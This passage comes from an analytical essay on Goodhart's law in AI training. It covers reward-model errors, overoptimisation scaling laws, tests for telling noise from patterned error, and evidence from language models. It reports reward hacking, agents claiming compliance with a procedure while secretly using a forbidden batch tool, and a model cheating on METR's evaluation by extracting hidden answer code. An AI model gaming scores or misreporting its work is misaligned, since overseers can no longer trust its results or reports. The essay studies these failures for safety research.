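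| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the power law, the penalty almost vanishes while the gain in score remains. The policy behaves exactly like the original model 99.999% of the time, so its average true value hardly changes, provided that true value is light-tailed. The result does not require the error to be independent of true value. But it proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome of training depends on how training proceeds.

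They also prove that if errors are independent and light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty reaches any level of true value as $\beta$ shrinks. This result needs tails thinner than any exponential, such as normal ones, but their definition of a light tail also includes $e^{-x}$. With that tail, the objective has no upper limit once $\beta$ falls to 1, so no best policy exists. If true value is standard normal, it has risen by only one standard deviation by then.

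A score with a fixed maximum cannot produce unlimited rewards, so capping the reward removes this failure, but it can create another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares, where profits really are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, the AI would have no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The results mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the original model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results are reassuring about ordinary text, but 16,000 samples reveal little about errors that occur once in a billion outputs,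 and the error can be heavy-tailed even when the score is light-tailed.

### When errors depend on true value

An objection to all the results that assume independence is that the most worrying errors do not behave like independent noise. Suppose the summariser learns to add a sentence assuring an AI judge that specialists have checked every figure. In ordinary summaries such a sentence might be rare and true. A search for high scores would produce it whether or not anyone had checked the figures, and it would raise the score most where the judge would otherwise have found mistakes, so the error would be largest on bad summaries. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

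In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the score's error averages zero at every level of true value and always has the same variance, but its tail is heavier for worse outputs. As selection by score becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected outputs falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work through two cases. In the first, true value and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For a high threshold $m$,

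$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

True value still rises without limit, although among the selected outputs its correlation with the score falls to zero. They call this "benign" and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light.

That conclusion relies on their assumption that true value varies more than the error does. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is $-0.25$, so stricter selection makes outputs worse. In this case, the score correlates negatively with true value even before selection. For jointly normal variables, a score that correlates positively with true value over ordinary outputs remains useful under any amount of selection.

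Light tails do not guarantee this for other kinds of dependence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal and the score is exactly right for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, good or bad. Closer to the average, the score includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected true value of the selected outputs tends to 0, but it should tend to 1, because the better middling outputs need smaller errors to reach a very high score. With either limit, removing the errors from excellent outputs stops expected true value from growing indefinitely, as it would if errors were independent and the same size everywhere.

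In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, true value cannot fall below 0 and averages 1, while the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when true value is smallest. Selecting for high scores drives true value to its minimum, which could not happen if the errors were independent. Surprisingly, true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Among outputs scoring above 100, average true value is about 1/10,000 if the error's tail is $x^{-2}$, and about 1/1,000,000 if it is $x^{-3}$. This is because, in their construction, a large error requires an even lower true value when the tail is lighter.

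| Result | Is error independent of true value? | Error | True value under ever-stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, threshold | Yes | Heavy-tailed, and heavier than true value | Returns to the original average |
| Kwa and colleagues, threshold | Yes | Thinner than any exponential | Grows without limit if true value can |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, bounded goal | Yes | Power law | Rises, then returns to the original average |
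| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, worst case | No | Tail heaviest for the worst outputs | Falls without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, jointly normal | Not required | Light-tailed, varies less than true value | Grows without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, second case | No | Heavy-tailed, largest for the worst outputs | Falls to its minimum |

The objection therefore refutes any claim that light tails are enough for safety, or that the worst outcome is a return to the starting point. It doesn't affect the result about the KL penalty, because that result doesn't assume independence. The 2025 paper gives two examples, but there is no general theorem yet about which kinds of dependence are harmless.

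### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when pushing a proxy higher eventually lowers the true objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

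They used both best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning, and measured the distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates. In both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. These curves fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

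Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's form from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than choosing the form after seeing all the results.

Larger proxies produced a smaller decline. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the bigger model did not exploit the proxy sooner. The KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, which makes KL a poor way to compare optimisation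 pressure between methods.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise cannot explain the decline, because true value would then always rise with the score. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value are dependent, since they found light tails in similar models. The two explanations are compatible, because the unfamiliar answers may be ones where high scores go with poor quality. Heavy-tailed independent errors could also produce a decline, but not below the starting level.

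The gold scorer is itself an imperfect model of human judgement, so the curves don't show any gap between its scores and what people want. The gold and proxy models also came from the same family and may have made the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they advise caution in applying the curves to systems that can.

### Later measurements

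Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula.

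Gao and colleagues also predicted the effect of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Three rounds would add $1.1\beta d$, and nine would add twice that. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulation. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvements began to level off after the third.

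The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true values of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and reveals nothing about the others, so a policy that uses it can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$. If $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt, the gain in true value is at most

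$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%. The formula gives a ceiling on the gain but does not by itself predict a decline beyond it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidate answers per prompt. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiments clearly show that extra comparisons bring slow gains, but they support the square root less firmly.

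Replacing a single learned score with a list of criteria does not remove the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on such lists, called rubrics, and tested them on a separate medical benchmark. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On two science datasets, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

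Wang and colleagues interpret the recurrence of overoptimisation as support for their hypothesis that optimisation systematically pushes policies to differ in ways the evaluator cannot detect. The curves only partly fit this hypothesis, because true performance improves at first in the experiments with a peak. Optimisation in those experiments initially produces real gains where the score is right, and eventually exploits the score's errors.

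That early improvement is not guaranteed either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward and tested it on 84 held-out questions. Accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, though it may be an average per token and so not comparable with the distances in the 2022 study. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Under threshold or best-of-$n$ selection, independent errors could at worst return accuracy to its starting level, so a loss this large suggests that the proxy specifically overrated wrong answers.

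## What would make the remainder noise rather than structure?

The legal reasoning model's proxy probably made errors that followed a pattern, but not all score errors do. People who ask whether the remainder is "only noise" often don't distinguish between patterns in the remainder as a whole and patterns in the score error.

### Patterns in the text and patterns in the error

For text, the remainder as a whole nearly always contains patterns. Two summaries with the same mark still follow the rules of English spelling and grammar, and a model could even write one in rhyming couplets. If the grader ignores rhyme and the library's readers don't care about it, the rhyme scheme is a pattern in the remainder that has no value.

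*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much pattern an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among programs that run within a time limit, it picks the one that minimizes the length of the program plus the number of bits still needed to specify the data once the program is known. The program's length is the "epiplexity", and the remaining bits are the random part. The measure ignores whether a pattern is relevant to any particular task, so a high epiplexity for the remainder would show that there is much to learn about the summaries, but not that the score has missed anything of value.

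The score error can have a pattern even when the outputs have almost none. For example, a grader of randomly generated passwords might overrate the long ones. Conversely, a grader might misjudge ordinary English summaries, which do have patterns, by amounts that follow no discernible rule.

### Noise relative to a class of predictors

Suppose specialists estimate the true value of several hundred summaries, and the library subtracts these estimates from the grader's marks to get the errors. A predictor is a rule that estimates the error from features of the summary, such as its length. The error is noise for a class of predictors if no predictor in the class does better than always guessing the average error.

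The error is noise relative to a class of predictors exactly when it has zero correlation with every predictor in the class. This holds if accuracy is measured by squared error and the class includes every rescaled and shifted version of its members. A predictor whose correlation with the error is $\rho$ can remove a share $\rho^2$ of the error's variance. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 2 marks and a correlation of 0.5 with length, allowing for length reduces the variance from 4 to 3 and the standard deviation to about 1.7.

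The Alignment Research Center developed a similar idea while looking for an algorithm that could estimate mathematical quantities from incomplete arguments. Its "principle of unpredictable errors" holds that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was too high, for instance, it should already have lowered the estimate.

One of ARC's examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Someone who has calculated none of them could reasonably guess 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which lowers it to 90 again. The full sum is 78, so the first estimate was 12 too high, but the person making it could not have predicted that. The digits are not random, so the error was unpredictable only relative to what the estimator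 knew.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, turn the principle into a formula. Applied to the library's grader, a score $S$ is "multiaccurate" for a class of predictors if, for every predictor $p$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(y) - S(y))\,p(y)\big] = 0$$

The average is over a chosen distribution of summaries. They prove that this holds exactly when adding a weighted combination of the predictors to the score cannot reduce its expected squared error. If the class includes a constant predictor, the average error must also be zero. The definition of noise above is looser, because it allows a grader to overrate every summary by the same amount.

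The score itself can be one of the predictors. In the contest between 1,000 drafts, those with higher scores had larger errors on average, and halving every score removes that pattern.

Christiano and colleagues reject multiaccuracy as a full account of ARC's principle, and ARC leaves open how to formalise the principle. Finding the right weights for even two simple predictors can be computationally infeasible, and a multiaccurate estimate of a quantity that must be positive can be negative. Despite these two problems, the library can check a short list of features against a sample of summaries.

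### How a stronger predictor changes the verdict

Suppose the grader judges 200-word summaries correctly but overrates 100-word and 300-word summaries by one mark. If the short and long summaries are equally common, the error is uncorrelated with length, so it is noise for predictors that add a fixed amount per word. But a predictor that uses the distance from 200 words can predict every error exactly. An error that is noise for a large class of predictors is also noise for any smaller class within it, but the reverse does not hold.

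Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family of predictors. For linear predictors, their measure is the share of variance explained, $R^2$, times the total variance. In their example, a reader without the key gets almost no information from an encrypted message until someone decrypts it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make the same point about a die roll, which is random only to a model that does not track the die's motion in enough detail. They add that some randomness in quantum mechanics is irreducible under any model. A grader's error on a fixed text is unlikely to be of that kind.

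An error can also be partly noise and partly structure. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, describe a theorem called the Regularity Lemma, which applies to any function with values between 0 and 1. A score error can be rescaled to fit that range. For any class of predictors with values in the same range and any tolerance $\epsilon$, the lemma guarantees a relatively simple function $h$, built from on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ uses of predictors in the class. If $g$ is the rescaled error, then

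$$\big|\mathbb{E}\big[p(y)\,(g(y) - h(y))\big]\big| \le \epsilon$$

for every predictor $p$ in the class. In other words, $h$ captures the part of the error that the class can model, and what is left is noise for that class, to within the tolerance. The lemma guarantees only that $h$ exists. Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning such a function from samples can be computationally hard.

### Fresh noise, hash errors and length bias

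Fresh rating noise changes each time someone rates the same summary, so averaging reduces it. If 100 raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 mark, the error of their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ marks. In the contest between 1,000 drafts, averaging 100 ratings of each draft would raise the winner's expected true value from 2.3 to about 3.2, nearly that of the best draft, but it would take 100,000 ratings. Rating only the winner again would take far fewer ratings and would show that its first score was too high, but not which draft was best.

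A fixed error can be just as hard to predict. A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random, and changing a single comma produces an unrelated number. Suppose the grader hashes each summary with a secret key, converts the hash into a number that looks like a draw from a standard normal distribution, and adds that number to the true value. The same summary then gets the same error every time, so averaging repeated scores doesn't help. The contest winner would still score about 4.6 however often the library rescored it.

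Modelling this error doesn't help either, unless the modeller has the key. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. An observer with the seed can predict the whole string, but to an observer with realistic computing power and no seed, it is almost completely unpredictable and has almost no learnable structure. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) cites a related proof that a randomly chosen function, with high probability, has a correlation of at most 1/10 with every function below a certain complexity. Fixed errors without a simple pattern are therefore easy to construct, though this doesn't show that trained graders have them.

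A search can exploit a hash error without predicting it, by scoring many drafts and keeping the one that scores highest. Training a policy to exploit the error is harder, because wording that happens to raise one paper's score does not help predict what will raise the next one's. The policy would have to memorise individual texts.

A length bias is easier both to exploit and to correct. Suppose the grader adds 0.5 marks for every 100 words, regardless of quality. A model that learns to write 400 extra words gains 2 marks on every paper, including papers it has never seen. But a developer who discovers the bias can correct for it by subtracting 0.5 marks per 100 words.

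An error described as "only noise" can still do harm. Fresh noise that averages zero leaves every policy's expected score unchanged, so it cannot make a score hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. In a Convergence Analysis post on the causes of Goodhart's law, Mateusz similarly treats mistakes about additive noise in an outcome as relatively mild, because they don't change which action is best. But fresh noise can still mislead a library that rates each draft once and keeps the highest-rated one. A hash error is a fixed part of each text's score, so it changes expected scores and can make a worse summary outscore a better one indefinitely.

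Haußmann and colleagues call uncertainty "systematic" if it persists even with unlimited data unless someone corrects the underlying assumptions. Both the hash error and the length bias fit this definition, but only the length bias is easy to find and subtract, so calling an error systematic doesn't settle whether anyone can correct it.

Whether more data would help also depends on what kind of data people can collect. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where all the uncertainty counts as lack of knowledge under the standard measure, yet no amount of training data reduces it. Similarly, if the library's raters never see the papers, a million more ratings would not reveal an incorrect patient count.

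### Why a pattern can fail after optimisation

What counts as noise depends on the distribution of outputs as well as the class of predictors, and optimisation changes that distribution. Suppose one ordinary summary in 10,000 contains the sentence assuring an AI judge that specialists have checked every figure, and the sentence adds 3 marks to the score error. If the rest of the error has a variance of 1, the sentence accounts for less than 0.1% of the error's variance. A sample of 500 summaries has about a 95% chance of not containing the sentence, so a model of the error fitted to that sample would probably not capture its effect.

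If training makes the sentence appear in half of all summaries, the sentence accounts for about 69% of the variance in the error. If training makes it appear in every summary, it adds a constant 3 marks to each score. The error would then count as noise again under the looser definition, although the grader would overrate every summary. A developer who checks for patterns therefore also has to check the average error.

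A pattern that the developer did find can also fail outside the range where it was measured. If the length bias was measured on summaries of 150 to 300 words, the same rate per word may not hold at 900. Haußmann and colleagues point out that more data from the original range does not solve this problem. Solving it usually requires data from the new range, recalibration or specific knowledge of how the two ranges differ.

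Mateusz distinguishes three ways in which a model of cause and effect can go wrong. The developer may have learned the wrong relationship, for example by fitting a straight line to a curve. The relationship may have been right until conditions changed, as when the library starts summarising papers in a new field. Or the developer may have broken a correct relationship by acting on it. For example, length might predict overrating among ordinary summaries because padding makes them long. Once the developer penalises length, the model may replace exact figures with vague phrases, so that short summaries are overrated too. Mateusz adds that, strictly speaking, an intervention cannot change a complete causal diagram. A relationship that seems to break must have depended on something the diagram left out, which here is the reason the summaries were long.

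### Three tests

Three tests help to tell these errors apart. The table gives the result to expect for each kind of error.

| Test | Fresh noise | Hash error | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the error repeat when the grader scores the same summary again? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do different evaluators share it? | No | Only if they use the same hash and key | Often |
| Do features of the summary predict it on new data? | No | No | Yes |

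The library can measure fresh noise without a specialist by marking the same summary twice and subtracting one mark from the other. The true value and any fixed error cancel, so the variance of the difference is twice that of the fresh noise. If the difference has a variance of 0.6, fresh noise has a variance of 0.3. If comparison with specialists gives a total error variance of 1, the other 0.7 persists, and averaging any number of runs would leave a standard deviation of about 0.84, though some of that may be the specialists' own mistakes. A reward model that always gives the same text the same score repeats its errors exactly, so the library learns nothing by scoring it again. It could instead reword a summary slightly without changing its quality or length, which would completely change a hash error but leave a length bias the same.

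The library can compare several graders with the specialists to see whether the graders make the same mistakes. Even a modest correlation between graders' errors limits how much averaging can reduce them. If 100 graders each have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and any two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.46, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent.

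If two graders differ by 2 marks, at least one is wrong by a mark or more, but comparing graders only with one another can miss errors they share. Young shows that disagreement among separately trained models can fall to zero while real uncertainty remains. For example, graders trained on the choices of raters who never saw the papers might all give the same high mark to the summary that says 12 patients.

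Whether features predict the error must be tested on new data, because a large enough set of features will appear to explain anything. If the library fits 50 irrelevant features to the errors on 500 summaries, they will account for about 10% of the variance on average, even if the errors are pure noise. On new summaries they would predict nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate of how predictable something is for a given family of predictors, if the family is not too complex. For typical families, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many examples.

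If the chosen features fail this test, the error is noise for predictors that use those features in the ways the library tried, but another feature may still predict it. Features that pass on summaries written before training may fail on those written afterwards, so the library would need specialists to assess new summaries from the model as training proceeds, including some of the highest-scoring ones.

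## What do measurements on language models show about the remainder?

Researchers have used versions of the three tests on language models and their evaluators to check whether an error repeats, whether different evaluators share it and whether features predict it. The results show that some score errors follow strong patterns, but not what share of the error is patterned, partly because researchers tend to find the patterns they look for. Other measurements concern the more basic point that models with equal scores can behave very differently.

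### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that training runs that differ only in these choices can produce models that have similar test scores but behave very differently on other data. Developers usually treat such models as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar test scores.

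One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days that people stay infectious. A ten-day infection with $\beta = 0.3$ and a two-day infection with $\beta = 0.7$ both grow at 0.2 a day, so a score that measures only the fit to early cases is the same for both. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious with the ten-day infection and under 5% with the two-day one.

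Their language experiments used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. They trained it five times from scratch and then adapted each copy 20 times to a task, changing only the random choices. In one task, the model works out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tested them on sentences whose wording determines the answer, but where a model may rely on stereotypes about professions instead. Across the 100 versions, the correlation between a version's tendency to link professions with women and the actual percentage of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

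A version's accuracy barely predicted its reliance on the stereotype. The rank correlation between the two was 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.28), but the versions' accuracies differed by at most half a percentage point, so there was little variation in accuracy to correlate with reliance.

The same thing happened with 50 image classifiers. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on an average of 16% of even the ordinary images, so their nearly equal scores came from partly different correct answers.

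Whether such a difference counts as noise depends on what someone is trying to predict. Random choices during training determined how heavily each version of BERT relied on the stereotype, so nobody could have predicted it from the training procedure. After training, though, this reliance was a stable property of each version, and a suitable set of sentences could reveal it.

### Equal outcomes from different procedures

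A score based on an AI agent's final text leaves out how the agent did the work. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions about procedure, using 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, six models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, were told to read 50 files one at a time. They also had a tool that could process the files in a batch, and a log recorded every tool they used.

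With the default wording, no model followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions, although the models agreed to it at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it and then used the batch tool in all ten of its sessions. No model followed the procedure in another 45 sessions, run with different amounts of randomness in the models' choice of words.

Ten non-expert volunteers then read the text of 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged whether the compliance was genuine, partial or false. Shin excluded one volunteer who knew about the tool logs. Agreement among the other nine was slight, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had really complied. If a majority means at least five of the nine votes, volunteers choosing at random among the three categories would also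 miss all 15 about one time in ten.

Shin claims that this gap between words and actions is "structurally inevitable" when training rewards only text, and that the data-processing inequality makes it undetectable from text, but neither claim follows. If the reward depends only on text, honest and dishonest sessions with the same text get the same reward, but this doesn't determine which kind training will produce. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. A single correction fixed all 30 default sessions in which Shin tried it.

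The data-processing inequality limits readers to the information the text contains, which may be a little or a lot. For example, a transcript that quoted an obscure detail from every file would be good evidence that the agent had opened them. AI judges given only the text of Shin's sessions classified 40% to 53% of them correctly on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

Compliance also varied widely by type of task. Across 900 sessions, it averaged 0% for reading files individually, 4% for masking personal data before analysing it, 20% for comparing sources one at a time and 97% for recording a reason for each decision. The type of task therefore predicts much of what the text omits. Shin attributes the ranking to what training rewards, since raters like detailed reasons and cannot see whether a model masked the data first. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure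 the rewards developers used.

The same problem affects tests of ability, because a model can pass by solving a task or by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On some tasks the model exploited the test environment instead of doing the work. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

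| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

One extra yes-or-no fact about each attempt, whether the model cheated, changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having noticed the cheating, because any cheating attempt it missed would count as a success.

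A score designed to capture the real goal can hide the same kind of difference. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a set of small grid games into text. In some of these games, an observed reward guides the agent and a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. One game tests whether an agent resists being switched off. Over 100 episodes, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an average hidden reward of 41.3, about the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile that switches it off for an item to collect and walked straight into it. A model that understood the tile and accepted being switched off could have earned the same reward, but the two models might behave very differently if the tile looked like something to avoid.

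### Features that predict an evaluator's errors

Researchers have looked in real reward models for biases like that of the hypothetical grader, which adds half a mark per 100 words. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for superficial traits, such as length and deferential formatting, that still influence a score after most other information about an answer has been lost.

Schneier (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Reward Modeling of Generative AI Systems*, reports on a study called SEAL that used regression to measure the influence of such traits. The researchers divided the features of answers into those a reward model should value and "spoiler" features it should not, then estimated how strongly each predicted the scores. The reward models responded clearly to the features they should value but were also notably sensitive to spoilers. This is evidence of patterned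 error only if the researchers sorted the features correctly. For instance, a longer answer is sometimes a better one.

SEAL also examined comparisons where AI labellers disagreed with people about which answer was better. In parts of that data, the reward models failed to match the human choice 26% of the time. The mismatches often involved ambiguous comparisons, so some may reflect noise in the human choices rather than bias in the reward models.

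Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested a less obvious feature, the similarity between a model and its judge. They had 39 models each answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in their own words. Nine judge models then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

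Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this. Their measure of similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would do so. Suppose that two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 25% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option about 8% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.33. If they actually agree on 60% of the questions, $\kappa$ is 0.4. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options, so a near-tie counts as less of a disagreement.)

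All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this arises because better models tend to resemble good judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The rest might be due to features the regression didn't include, such as writing style.

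One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the ranking was reversed, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scoring 51%. Independent marking errors could not explain such a gap, because over 8,707 questions they would typically shift the average by only about half a percentage point. The comparison is imperfect, since a model may be better at choosing from a list than at answering in its own words.

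### Errors that evaluators share

A likely reason for the favouritism that Goel and colleagues measured is that a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. If so, replacing a judge with a different model helps only when the new judge makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. Their data predate the models of 2026, so the trend may have changed since.

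Combining several reward models directly tests how much of their error they share, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Berant and colleagues (2023) trained groups of reward models on the same preference data. Models that performed similarly on ordinary answers could score answers very differently once a policy had trained against one of them. Training a policy to score well on one reward model did not necessarily raise its score on another. Part of the error was therefore specific to each reward model, which is the same underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues had found in other systems.

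Averaging reduced the overoptimisation. It worked better when the reward models had separate pretraining (the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text) than when they differed only in later training. But even separately pretrained models had errors in common, and policies still exploited some of them. Averaging could therefore remove only the part of each reward model's error that the others did not share.

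A later experiment combined models from different developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve problems while four models judged its solutions. The reward was the average of the judges' log-probabilities of answering "Yes" to a question about the solution. It changed more smoothly during training than it had with one judge, as one would expect if averaging cancelled some noise. The model still exploited the judges, apparently because it found strategies that worked on all of them. However, one of the four judges was the model in training, so the experiment doesn't test a fully independent panel.

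When evaluators share errors, their agreement is also a poor sign of accuracy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to how wrong the models were. They attributed this partly to all the reward models having started from the same language model.

Differences between models can also be useful. Goel and colleagues trained the stronger model in each of 12 pairs on data labeled by the weaker one. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less similar, which suggests that the weaker model's labels contained knowledge the stronger one lacked.

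### Predicting the side effects of preference data

A preference comparison records one bit, which of two answers is better. The answers may differ in many ways, and a model trained on them may learn differences that had nothing to do with the choice. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict these side effects before training.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusing a request or discussing religion. The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together, and grouped the comparisons by the topics that appear in either answer. Then, for each group of comparisons $B_k$ and each group of features $R_m$, they calculated

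$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i\in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i\notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

where $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the features appear more in the preferred answer of comparison $i$ and negative if they appear more in the rejected one.

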